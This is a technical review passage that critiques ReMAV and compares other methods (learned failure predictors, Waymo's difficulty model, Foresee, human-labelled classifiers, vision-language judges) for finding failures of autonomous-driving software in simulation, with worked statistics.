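The system under test is a neural network that Sharif and Marijan trained by reinforcement learning for about a million steps. It receives a 168 by 168 pixel colour image from a front camera and picks one of nine driving actions. Its training reward increased with distance and forward speed, with deductions of 100 for a collision and 0.5 for being off the road. ReMAV treats the network as a black box.

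All driving takes place in Town 3, a map in the open-source simulator CARLA. In the three scenarios, the vehicle drives alone on a straight road, meets a pedestrian crossing the road, or approaches a three-way intersection with other vehicles. Sharif and Marijan recorded 50 undisturbed runs of 2,000 steps in each scenario, for a total of 300,000 state-action pairs.

They then trained two more neural networks. The imitator is a driving policy that learns to drive like the vehicle. The discriminator receives a state and an action and returns D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the vehicle and not from the imitator. The procedure follows adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for learning rewards from demonstrations:

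1. The imitator drives in the simulator while the program records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains to tell the vehicle's pairs from the imitator's.
3. The program gives each of the imitator's pairs a reward, R = log D − log(1 − D).
4. The imitator trains to earn a higher reward, which means producing pairs that look more like the vehicle's.
5. The loop starts again with the improved imitator.

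R is zero when the discriminator rates both possible sources of a pair as equally likely (D = 0.5). It is 2.2 when D is 0.9, and −4.6 when D is 0.01. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives the same formula for AIRL.

Camera images are too large for a small discriminator, so ReMAV first passes them through VGG-16, an image-recognition network, which reduces each image to 12,800 numbers. The imitator has only 20 units in each layer before its output.

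Sharif and Marijan's description of ReMAV as working from offline data applies to the vehicle's recordings but not to the imitator, which has to drive in the simulator throughout its training. That driving should count toward the simulator budget. Training for all three scenarios took up to eight hours.

### The threshold

Once training is over, the discriminator scores the vehicle's own decisions. The vehicle drives without disturbances, and the program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores in each scenario. The threshold is

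β = μ − 2σ

which came to −12.05 on the straight road, −3.847 with the pedestrian and −10.92 at the intersection. In the test runs, the program computes R at every step and adds noise at the next step if R is below β.

Two standard deviations is a familiar cut-off because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of its mean, with 2.3% below the lower limit. Sharif and Marijan also assume the 95% for skewed distributions, where it need not hold. For example, if a fifth of the steps score −8 and the rest score 2, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 4, and the threshold is −8, so 20% of the steps lie at the threshold. This is the largest share that any distribution can have at or below the threshold, because Cantelli's inequality gives a maximum of 1/(1 + k²) for a cut-off k standard deviations below the mean. If scores are instead spread evenly over a range, none fall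 below the threshold, because two standard deviations are more than the distance from the mean to the bottom of the range.

The share of steps that receive noise therefore depends on the shape of the distribution and has no fixed relation to danger. ReMAV will usually disturb some of the lowest-scoring steps even if the vehicle never fails. A tester who wants to disturb 5% of the steps would do better to select the lowest-scoring 5% directly.

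In the experiments, ReMAV disturbed 9.8% of the steps on average, over four times the share expected if the scores were normally distributed. Skewed scores could explain this. The noise may also have contributed by pushing the vehicle into unfamiliar situations, which may score low and trigger more noise. The 20% limit applies only to the undisturbed driving used to set the threshold.

### Results in the three scenarios

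The tests used two kinds of noise. Image noise changes each value in the camera image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. Action noise adds a random number between 0 and 0.001 to the actions of pedestrians and other vehicles. Each kind had 50 runs of 1,500 steps per scenario, except that the straight road has no other road users and so had image noise only. The failure rates were as follows:

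| Scenario and failure | No noise | Image noise | Action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: hits an object | 0% | 0% | – |
| Straight: off the road | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Pedestrian: hits an object | 0% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| Pedestrian: hits the pedestrian | 0.8% | 32.8% | 48.8% |
| Pedestrian: off the road | 21.4% | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| Three-way: hits a vehicle | 5.4% | 37.5% | 41.1% |
| Three-way: hits an object | 3.5% | 24.9% | 21.5% |
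| Three-way: off the road | 18.9% | 69.8% | 49.8% |

On the straight road, the vehicle strayed mostly near the start and end of a run and then recovered. When there was a pedestrian, it often failed to brake. In some runs it swerved off the road to avoid the pedestrian, and sometimes hit an object instead. At the intersection, it could still slow down in time, but often left the road afterwards.

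Sharif and Marijan also tested two simpler ways of placing the noise. One added it at random steps and the other at every step:

| Placement of noise | Steps with noise | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8% | 11% |
| Constant | 100% | 11.2% |
| ReMAV | 9.8% | 34.3% |

ReMAV also caused collisions sooner. At the intersection, the first collision came after an average of 47 seconds with ReMAV, 25 minutes with constant noise and 45 minutes with random noise. A run lasts about 200 seconds, so the simpler tests took several complete runs to produce a collision.

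### What counts as a failure

The column headings in Sharif and Marijan's results have percent signs, but the numbers below them are fractions. Their 0.328 for pedestrian collisions means 32.8%, as the accompanying text makes clear. Their summary gives increases of 35% for collisions with vehicles, 23% for collisions with objects, 48% for collisions with pedestrians and 50% for leaving the road, but these are differences in percentage points. The rate of pedestrian collisions rose about sixtyfold relative to its starting value.

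Sharif and Marijan calculate an error rate within each run and then average over the runs, so the rates are not shares of failed runs. One failed run in 50 would be 2%, but the undisturbed vehicle's rate of pedestrian collisions is 0.8%. A rate of 0.8% probably means 12 of the 1,500 steps. If so, a vehicle that leaves the road and stays there adds to the count at every step, and one long excursion can raise the rate more than several short ones.

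Even this reading doesn't fit all the figures. With the pedestrian, the vehicle first left the road after an average of 176 seconds. That leaves about 12% of a 200-second run, yet the reported off-road rate is 34%. So the rates can show that one test went worse than another, but converting them into a number of accidents would be risky.

The headline figure of 34.3% is the plain average of the 13 non-zero rates in the two noise columns above. It pools collisions and driving off the road, as well as both kinds of noise. The same calculation for the undisturbed vehicle gives 10.0%. The rates for random and constant noise, 11% and 11.2%, are therefore only slightly higher than the rate without noise. With the zeros included, the averages are 31.9% for ReMAV and 6.3% for undisturbed driving.

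The printed margins of error are mostly below 0.3 percentage points, which is about what one would get by treating all 75,000 steps in the 50 runs as independent. For a rate of 50%, the standard error would then be 0.18 points. But successive steps are far from independent, since a car that is off the road now will probably still be off it a moment later. With only 50 runs, the real uncertainty is likely to be much larger.

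### What the score measures

Suppose that the discriminator trains on equally many pairs from the vehicle and from the imitator, and becomes as accurate as possible. If a certain pair makes up a share v of the vehicle's driving and a share w of the imitator's, then v/(v + w) of all examples of this pair come from the vehicle. The best possible D equals this fraction, and the score becomes

R = log(v/(v + w)) − log(w/(v + w)) = log(v/w)

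An ideal score is thus the logarithm of how many times more often the vehicle produces the pair than the imitator does. Some made-up numbers show what follows:

| Situation and action | Vehicle, v | Imitator, w | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its lane on an empty road | 30% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Brakes in good time for a pedestrian | 2% | 0.02% | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| Brakes too late for a pedestrian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
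| Drives close to the kerb | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 | −4.6 |

Late braking is the most dangerous decision in the table, but it scores zero because the imitator has copied it. Driving close to the kerb gets the lowest score because the imitator does it a hundred times as often as the vehicle does.

If the imitator were perfect, v would equal w for every pair, and every score would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so no step could fall below the threshold and ReMAV would never add noise. The method therefore works only while the imitator still makes mistakes. Such a small network probably does, but this means the same decision by the same vehicle can score differently depending on how long the imitator has trained.

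ReMAV's scores are also too extreme to be ideal log ratios. At −12.05, the threshold for the straight road, a pair would have to be 171,000 times as common in the imitator's driving as in the vehicle's. Since pairs scoring below the threshold can't make up more than 100% of the imitator's driving, they can make up at most 1/171,000 of the vehicle's, or about 6 steps in a million. (The limit is 18 in a million if one discriminator learned from all three scenarios in equal parts.) Yet on the straight road the first noise came after two seconds on average, and even one step below the threshold in each run of 1,500 steps would be 667 in a million. The discriminator may still rank the steps in a useful order, but the size of its scores can't be taken literally.

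### The discriminator in the original AIRL

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid the problem of the perfect imitator. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains an imitator against a discriminator. They call GAIL's discriminator "unsuitable as a reward", because it ends up returning 0.5 for everything. Their own discriminator has a special form:

D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

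Here π(a | s) is the probability that the imitator takes action a in state s, which the program can look up, and f is the function to be learned. Putting this D into the formula for the reward gives

R = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

With a perfect imitator, D is again 0.5 and R, which is used to train the imitator, is again zero everywhere. The result to keep is f, which equals log π(a | s) rather than zero. Because the imitator now acts exactly like the demonstrator, this is also the log probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

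ReMAV's discriminator instead ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and has no separate f. In this respect it resembles GAIL's, although Sharif and Marijan call their algorithm AIRL. After training they keep R, which vanishes as the imitator improves.

For a failure search, f would be easier to interpret than R. A low f means the vehicle rarely takes that action in that situation. If it chooses evenly among its nine actions, f is log(1/9), or −2.2, for each of them. If it always takes the same action, f is 0 for that action. The average of −f over the vehicle's choices is their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. An ideal R is the same for even and fixed choices, because a good imitator copies both equally well. Neither f nor R measures danger, though. If the vehicle always drives on when a pedestrian steps out, f is 0 for that action too.

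Fu and colleagues also split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a correction for where the action leads. If the demonstrator's true reward depends only on the state, and each action has a single possible outcome, the first part recovers this reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states that AIRL can identify a state-only reward up to a constant. The split is meant to keep the reward usable when the environment changes. In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the learned state-only reward made the robot turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 points, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −58.8.

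A reward of this kind would suit failure testing, in which the tester deliberately changes the conditions. Sharif and Marijan could have checked such a reward against the one they used to train the vehicle.

### Do low scores lead to failures?

Even so, low scores may mark weak points for a different reason. A clumsy imitator probably spends much of its time near the kerb or too close to other road users. Such situations are rare for the vehicle but common for the imitator, so the score is low when the vehicle gets into one. The vehicle also has little room for error there. "Untypical" describes these moments better than "uncertain", but the scores might still be useful to a tester if noise at these moments does cause more failures.

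The differences between scenarios don't support this. The straight road had the lowest threshold and the largest share of steps with noise, but no collisions. The pedestrian scenario had a positive average score, which Sharif and Marijan interpret as good driving, but the vehicle's pedestrian collision rate there reached 48.8%. These differences are weak evidence against the score, because a straight road without traffic has little to collide with. A fairer test compares different placements of noise in the same scenario.

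The test with constant noise does this, and its result is puzzling. Constant noise also disturbs the vehicle whenever the score is low. If small disturbances at those moments cause failures, constant noise should have caused many as well. At the intersection it did not:

| Three-way intersection | No noise | Constant image noise | Constant action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a vehicle | 5.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
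| Hits an object | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Off the road | 18.9% | 12.3% | 1.0% |

Averaged over both kinds of noise, the failure rate was 4.6%, half that of the undisturbed vehicle.

Constant noise might change the vehicle's course from the first step, for example by making it stop early, so that it never reaches the states that ReMAV would have disturbed. The batches of runs may instead have differed for reasons unrelated to the noise, such as how the traffic developed. The off-road rate fell from 18.9% to 1.0%, which is hard to attribute to a disturbance that was supposed to make driving more difficult. If chance can produce a difference this large, it could also account for part of ReMAV's increase.

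The noise is so weak that this second explanation is worth taking seriously. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 levels. A deviation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a thousandth of a level if they run from 0 to 255. Such a small change can alter the vehicle's choice when two actions are almost equally attractive. But according to Sharif and Marijan, noise of this strength in fewer than a tenth of the steps raised the rate of pedestrian collisions from 0.8% to 32.8%, while the same noise in all steps had very little effect.

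Two more tests would help settle this. The first would add noise to a random 9.8% of steps, in stretches as long as ReMAV's and with the same traffic. The existing random test used five times as much noise as ReMAV, so it changed both the amount and the timing. The second would run the whole ReMAV procedure with the noise set to zero, to measure how much the failure rates vary on their own.

Another limitation is that all results come from one neural network, trained by one method and tested in the simulator where it had learned to drive. Even without noise, the vehicle was off the road about a fifth of the time in two of the three scenarios, perhaps because its training reward penalized this so little. A few ordinary runs are enough to find such a fault, so ReMAV would be more useful for a vehicle that rarely fails, but Sharif and Marijan didn't test one. They name other kinds of driving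 software as a next step.

The journal version, Sharif and Marijan's *ReMAV* (2024), reports the same four headline increases. No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the experiment or use the method on another vehicle, so the evidence for ReMAV still comes from this one set of runs.

### Comparisons with other searches

Sharif and Marijan also compare ReMAV with two published methods. The figures for those two come from different set-ups, and Sharif and Marijan acknowledge that the methods "cannot be equally compared".

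BayesOpt looks for lines that mislead a vehicle's camera when drawn on the road. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each test using a statistical model fitted to the results so far. Over 600 runs at a three-way intersection, BayesOpt had rates of 2.5% each for collisions with objects and leaving the road. ReMAV's rates were 24.9% and 69.8% over 50 runs. But BayesOpt tested a different vehicle, without other traffic, and ReMAV's vehicle was off the road 18.9% of the time before anyone disturbed it, more than seven times BayesOpt's off-road rate. Sharif and Marijan also count 400 training iterations for BayesOpt on a straight road and 166 for ReMAV, but these counts measure different work, because each BayesOpt iteration is an attempt to make the vehicle fail, while ReMAV's iterations train the imitator and the discriminator.

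The other comparison is with the DriveSim trial of the backward algorithm, which took 4,060 steps and ten hours. Sharif and Marijan report 925 steps and eight hours for ReMAV. Their step count covers only the test phase, so it excludes the 100,000 steps recorded for the pedestrian scenario and all the driving that the imitator did in training. The 4,060 steps are also incomplete, since they exclude the search in the faster simulator. The difference in hours is weak evidence about the methods because DriveSim is so slow.

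Sharif and Marijan also make a timing error when they equate the 925 steps with about 55 seconds. In their own results, 55 seconds is the average time until the first action noise in the pedestrian scenario, and the first collision comes after 132 seconds. At 1,500 steps in about 200 seconds, 925 steps would take about 123 seconds, which is close to the 132 seconds before the first collision.

### Which failures ReMAV calls likely

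Sharif and Marijan aim to find "likely failure events", meaning situations in which the vehicle will probably fail if something disturbs it, not failures that are common on the road. The noise has a known distribution, but the program does not use that distribution to favor more probable disturbances. The measured failure rates also do not estimate the overall failure probability, because the program adds noise only when the score is low.

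ReMAV has one advantage over a search that can set up any situation. The vehicle drives undisturbed until ReMAV first adds noise, so the search starts from situations that the vehicle reaches by itself in the simulator's traffic.

Within that traffic, however, the score favours rare situations. The imitator's share w can't exceed 1, so an ideal score log(v/w) can't be lower than log v. A decision that makes up 1% of the vehicle's driving, however dangerous, therefore scores at least −4.6, well above the thresholds for the straight road and the intersection. A faulty everyday manoeuvre, such as a left turn across traffic, may never receive any noise.

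## Learning a danger score from failures, near misses and human labels

ReMAV's score measures how unusual a decision is for the vehicle, which is at best an indirect sign of danger. A more direct approach is to collect examples of dangerous and harmless situations and train a program to tell them apart. Getting enough dangerous examples is difficult. A vehicle that fails once in 100,000 runs produces about ten failures in a million runs, too few to train a neural network. Researchers have therefore taken their labels from the failures of weaker software, from near misses and from people's judgement.

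### Learning from weaker versions of the same program

Uesato and colleagues train a network to estimate f(x), the probability that a run starting from initial condition x fails. In their driving test, x is the shape of a race track with no other traffic, described by 12 numbers, and a failure is a collision with a wall. In their humanoid test, x is the body's starting pose and a failure is a fall.

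If f were perfect, the fastest way to see a failure would be to run the most dangerous initial condition again and again. A learned f makes mistakes, and the condition with the highest score of all may be one of them, so the search keeps changing its candidates:

1. Draw n initial conditions at random from the distribution that the program is meant to handle. The team used 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses.
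2. Score all of them with f, which takes very little time compared with a simulation.
3. Run the simulator only from the condition with the highest score.
4. Repeat until a run fails.

The distribution in step 1 serves as the disturbance model, so the search can't produce a track that would never occur. Among the tracks it draws, the search still favors dangerous ones over common ones.

The finished program fails too rarely to supply enough examples for training the predictor f, so the team trained it on earlier versions of the same program, which they call the continuation approach. A program fails far more often while it is still learning, and the training records already contain the initial condition and outcome of every run. The predictor also receives the stage of training that the program had reached and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise in the program's actions. The team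 left out the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and used the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose that the failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g depends only on the initial condition and h only on the version θ of the program. A hairpin might then be ten times as dangerous as a gentle bend for every version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. They reveal little about h for the finished program, but the search doesn't need h, because multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

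The team tested five separately trained programs in each domain. The table gives the medians, with the ranges in brackets:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per failure, random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Runs per failure, with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Saving in runs | 198-fold (65–250) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

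The humanoid's larger reduction in runs doesn't mean that its predictor was better. With 1,000 random tracks and a failure rate of one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one track would produce a failure, so even a perfect predictor would need at least 1.6 runs per failure. The same calculation gives a minimum of 11.5 runs for the humanoid. The actual medians were 5 for driving and 33 for the humanoid, both about three times the minimum. When the team drew ten times as many candidates, the medians fell to 3 and 11, so the very highest scores still corresponded to dangerous conditions.

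All these savings leave out the runs needed to produce the training records. Uesato and colleagues already had those records because they had trained the programs themselves, but an outside tester who receives a finished black box would have to produce them. Producing 200,000 humanoid runs to save 110,000 per failure would reduce the total only if the tester wanted at least two failures. In the driving test, producing 150,000 runs would do so only after about 150 failures.

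### When the weaker versions fail differently

The continuation approach relies on the finished program failing in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. If early versions of a car ran wide in sharp bends, but the finished version takes bends well and brakes for the shadows of bridges, the predictor would keep directing the search to sharp bends. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient in such cases.

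In one comparison, which shows how far the assumption held, they replayed the initial conditions that had led to failures in training, starting with the most recent, instead of using a predictor. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as with the predictor. For one of the five controllers, none of the old failures recurred. The controllers had learned to cope with most of the particular poses that once made them fall, but still had trouble with similar poses, which the predictor could recognise.

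The humanoid predictor also has some protection against overlooking unfamiliar poses. It scores a new pose by averaging the outcomes of the 32 most similar poses in the records, giving more weight to closer matches. If no recorded pose is close, the formula returns a failure probability near one half. This is very high for a program that falls once in 110,000 runs, so the search will try the pose. This helps only if the new kind of failure starts from an unfamiliar pose.

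Another remedy is to retrain the predictor for every version of the vehicle. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* to choose training scenarios for a simulated car. They have a library of 65,494 highway scenarios in which up to four other vehicles try to hit the car. In each round, they run the current version of the car in 4,096 of these, train a predictor on the outcomes and use it to score the whole library. In a separate test, the predictor correctly predicted the outcome of 88.1% of the scenarios it had not seen, compared with 62% for always guessing the more common outcome.

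To see whether the scores reflected the weaknesses of a particular car, the team made a trained car less aware of vehicles ahead on its left. The share of selected scenarios with a vehicle in that position rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. A failure search needs this kind of sensitivity, but here it depends on accidents being common. If the car failed once in 100,000 runs, 4,096 runs would usually contain no failures for the predictor to learn from.

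A search can also produce its own labels as it runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods with comments from industry, describes AutoFuzz, a testing tool that trains a network on the results so far and uses it to pick the next scenarios to modify. Practitioners found the idea promising but could not yet use such a tool on a large scale, because many of their scenarios are replays of recorded drives, which they cannot freely change.

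### Near misses from many planners

Companies simulate their driving software constantly, and the results can serve as labels. At Waymo, a new planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, controls the car in simulations based on short recordings of real drives. Engineers examine the simulations that go badly. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, used the simulation results to train a "difficulty model", which scores a recording without running a simulation.

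A recording counts as positive if the simulated planner caused a collision or a near miss. Collisions that were another road user's fault, which were a problem in the early AST studies, don't count. Including near misses increases the number of positives, though the team doesn't report how many positives were near misses.

The model works in three steps:

1. A program draws two images of the recording from above. One shows the car's own path, and the other shows the road and the paths of everyone else.
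2. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. This network learned by deciding whether two images came from the same recording, a task that requires no safety labels.
3. A small network turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1.

Only the small network needs labelled examples, and it had 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative ones. So few positives were probably enough because the network that produces the embedding had already learned to summarise traffic scenes from unlabelled recordings.

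The team doesn't give a standard measure of how well the difficulty model ranks recordings. Instead, they tested its scores on a different planner, which had learned to drive by imitating recordings made at least six months after those used for the difficulty model. They divided 20,000 randomly chosen test recordings into ten groups by score and had this planner drive in all of them. Its collision rate rose clearly from the low-scoring groups to the high-scoring ones. The rates at which it left the road or its route also rose, though less consistently. The difficulty model was never trained on this planner's results, so its scores carry over from one planner to another.

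The scores were also useful for choosing training data:

| Training recordings | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| All | 1.46% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% |
| The tenth with the lowest scores | 4.15% |
| The tenth with the highest scores | 1.23% |
| A tenth, shifting gradually towards high scores | 1.25% |

The score may have succeeded partly just because it measures how busy the road is. In about half of a random sample of Waymo's recordings, nothing moves except the car itself, and in another quarter the other road users may be too far away to matter. When the team needed recordings with at least eight other vehicles that a program could control, the highest-scoring group supplied 32 times as many as the lowest-scoring group. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that discards nearly empty roads might achieve some of the same effect, but they did not test one. For a failure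 search, it matters more whether the score can pick out the dangerous cases among busy scenes.

The model also averages over many planners so that it learns which situations are difficult in general. A tester can therefore use its scores for a new planner before the first run, but the scores would not reflect a weakness that only the new planner has, such as poor awareness of vehicles ahead on the left. Waymo's difficulty model can choose the first few thousand runs, and if these contain enough failures, a predictor for the particular planner, such as Niu and colleagues', can take over.

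### Searching around near misses

Near misses can also be starting points for a search. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present a tool called Foresee, which takes a simulated run without a collision and looks for moments when a small change might have caused one:

1. Find the vehicles that came within 10 m of the car and the pedestrians who came within 50 m.
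2. Check whether their paths crossed the car's path, or would have come within 2 m of it if the car had moved slightly differently.
3. Rank these moments by risk.
4. Cut out 6 or 10 seconds around the riskiest moments.
5. Run four variations of each clip, in which the nearest road user has a different model (a faster car, for instance) or a random steering angle.

Foresee's forecaster uses a fixed geometric rule rather than a learned one. The learned score in the experiment comes from SelfOracle, a competing method. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs images, on camera images from ordinary driving. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so SelfOracle treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of risk. Like ReMAV, it uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger.

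Naziri and colleagues tested two driving programs, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the CARLA simulator. With 10-second clips and up to four moments per run, they found the following numbers of collisions, averaged over three repetitions:

| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | Transfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| By SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| By Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

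In total, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. On Transfuser, the improvements were 37% and 21%, and the difference from random choice was very small by the team's statistical measure. Foresee had the exact positions and speeds of all road users, while SelfOracle had only the image from the front camera, so the result does not show that geometric rules are better than learned scores in general.

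The team also searched around every second of InterFuser's runs, which took 43 days of computing. With 10-second clips, this exhaustive search found 233 collisions, and Foresee found 40% as many. With 6-second clips, Foresee found 27% as many as the exhaustive search. Because the clips in the exhaustive search overlap, it may have counted some collisions more than once, and Foresee's real coverage may be higher than these percentages. With the longer clips, Foresee found 14.6 collisions per hour, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

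Many of the collisions may not be the car's fault. The random steering angle can be any value the simulator accepts, and the most common result was a collision from the side, as you would expect if another vehicle swerved into the car. Naziri and colleagues don't check who was responsible or assign probabilities to their variations.

They did train one danger score of their own, a classifier, to test whether simple measurements could identify the near misses that turn into collisions. Its inputs were the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. The classifier recognised 64% to 86% of the near misses that led to a collision in four of the five traffic scenarios, and 31% in the fifth. But only 12% to 41% of its alarms were correct. The three measurements evidently leave out much of what decides whether a small change leads to a crash.

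### Labels from people

People can recognise danger in a run that ended well, so a tester who relies on their judgement doesn't have to wait for failures. But labelling takes time. To use that time efficiently, Du and Driggs-Campbell took some of their highway states from random runs and others from a search guided by the distance to the vehicle ahead, which produces more dangerous states. People labelled each state as dangerous or safe, and the training set contained equal numbers of both. The team reports that the classifier's performance levelled off after a manageable number of labels.

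The classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights. Each pass through the network draws new weights and so gives a slightly different answer. After several passes, the program computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the answers. At every step before the end of the run, the reward is

(1 − σ²) β μ + σ² h

where h is the distance heuristic and β is a constant that brings the two terms to a similar size. When the passes agree, σ² is close to zero and the reward depends almost entirely on the classifier. When they disagree, the heuristic gains weight.

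The heuristic gets at most a quarter of the weight, however, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.25. It reaches that maximum when half the passes return 0 and the other half return 1. The passes may also agree on a wrong answer, particularly in a situation unlike any that people labelled. The heuristic also needs the right sign. Du and Driggs-Campbell define h as the distance to the vehicle ahead, but a search that maximised this distance would keep the car safe, so their program presumably reverses the sign.

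#### Scores from the vehicle's own Q-values

The team compared the classifier with a score that needs no labels. Their car is driven by a Q-network, which assigns each possible action a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. The score is the highest Q-value minus the average over all actions, so it is large when a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward. The tester has to read the Q-values inside the driving software to compute the score, and so can no longer treat the software as a black box.

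Some made-up Q-values for the car's five actions show how this score can mislead a search:

| Situation | Q-values | Highest minus average | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 1.2 | No |
| Vehicles ahead and on both sides, all at a safe distance | 10, −10, −10, −10, −10 | 16 | No |
| A crash that no action can prevent | −10, −10, −10, −10, −10 | 0 | Yes |

The car surrounded by traffic gets the highest score even though it only has to keep driving as before. The unavoidable crash scores zero because all actions are equally bad. People watching from outside would easily label both cases.

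#### More dangerous, but not more probable

Du and Driggs-Campbell measured the share of states in each failing run that were unsafe under RSS, the formal safety rules used earlier to assign blame. Compared with the distance heuristic alone, the Q-value score raised this share only slightly. The classifier trained on human labels raised it in both starting configurations, and in one of them the median rose from 21% to 32%. RSS is a good test because its rules are independent of the human labels. The classifier's runs also contained more danger when people labelled the states, but this is weaker evidence because the classifier was trained to find what people label as dangerous.

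The rise from 21% to 32% means that the car spent more of the time before the failure driving unsafely. It does not mean that the search found more failures, because all the runs in this comparison end in failure. The reward encourages long stretches of unsafe driving because the program earns points for every dangerous state and none for the collision itself. These stretches are useful to developers, who can see the car make several mistakes in one run.

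The classifier leads the search to more dangerous failures but not to more probable ones, because the reward contains no likelihood term. The search can therefore make eight drivers behave in a combination that may never occur on a real road.

### Vision-language models as judges

People can't label millions of states, but a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts both images and text, could do it instead. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models agree with people. They had people watch recordings of human drivers and judge whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. People labelled 10,732 recordings, which the team cut into 33,577 two-second windows. Of the 1,083 windows in the test set, 23.3% showed unreasonable driving.

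The main measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50%:

| Scorer | AUC | Accuracy, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scoring directly | 48.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring directly | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| EPDMS, a standard set of driving rules | 57.7% | 66.9% |
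| Ordinary supervised classifier | 58.4% | 77.0% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9% | 80.9% |

Because 76.7% of the windows show reasonable driving, a program that approved every window would be as accurate as GPT-5.4. The AUC shows that GPT-5.4 could not rank the windows at all.

DriveJudge did much better with a vision-language model that selects which of seven driving rules apply to a scene, instead of giving a score itself. If a car has to edge around an obstacle, for example, the model can set aside the rule about staying in lane. Ordinary code then uses exact geometric calculations to measure how well the driver followed the remaining rules, and the results are averaged with fixed weights.

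The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed rules, because Sun and colleagues deliberately selected recordings in which human drivers had scored badly under those rules. Newer general models may also do better than the two in the table. More importantly, the team measured agreement about the quality of human driving, and nobody has yet shown that DriveJudge's score helps a search find more failures of driving software.

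*Robusto-2* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to questions about driving videos from Lima and New York. In one question, they estimate the probability of a crash immediately after the video ends. On the group of reasoning questions that includes this one, the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true for ratings of scene features, such as clutter.

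Speed also matters, because a search may need a score at every step. One fast method uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. The tester describes a dangerous or safe scene in a sentence, and the score is how closely the camera image matches it. Larger models can give more detailed assessments, but *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses both kinds of model to train a driving program, notes that the larger ones take much longer to respond. Its scoring runs separately from the simulation so that the simulator doesn't have to wait.

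### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that one state in 10,000 leads to a failure, and that a classifier flags 95% of those states (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the safe ones (its specificity). Among a million states, it flags 95 of the 100 that lead to failure, but also 49,995 of the 999,900 safe ones. That makes about 526 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged state has only a 0.19% chance of leading to failure.

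A score with this many false alarms would be useless as a warning to a passenger, but it is still valuable in a search because each false alarm adds only one more simulation. The tester needs about 527 runs per failure on average when starting from flagged states, compared with 10,000 in random testing.

A search can do better still by starting with the highest scores. Suppose that the scores of safe states follow a bell curve, and that those of failing states follow another of the same width, centred further up. Raising the threshold then removes false alarms much faster than true ones:

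| Threshold | Failures flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 95 | 49,995 | 526 |
| At the average score of failing states | 50 | about 500 | 10 |
| One standard deviation higher | 16 | about 9 | 0.6 |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, with an AUC of 99%. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so a score can rank states very well even when nearly all its alarms are false. However, the last row depends heavily on the assumption that the scores follow bell curves. If just 100 of the 999,900 safe states had extremely high scores, perhaps because of wrong labels, they would outnumber the 16 failures at the top of the list. Uesato and colleagues' experiment with more candidates is reassuring because it tested the top of the ranking directly.

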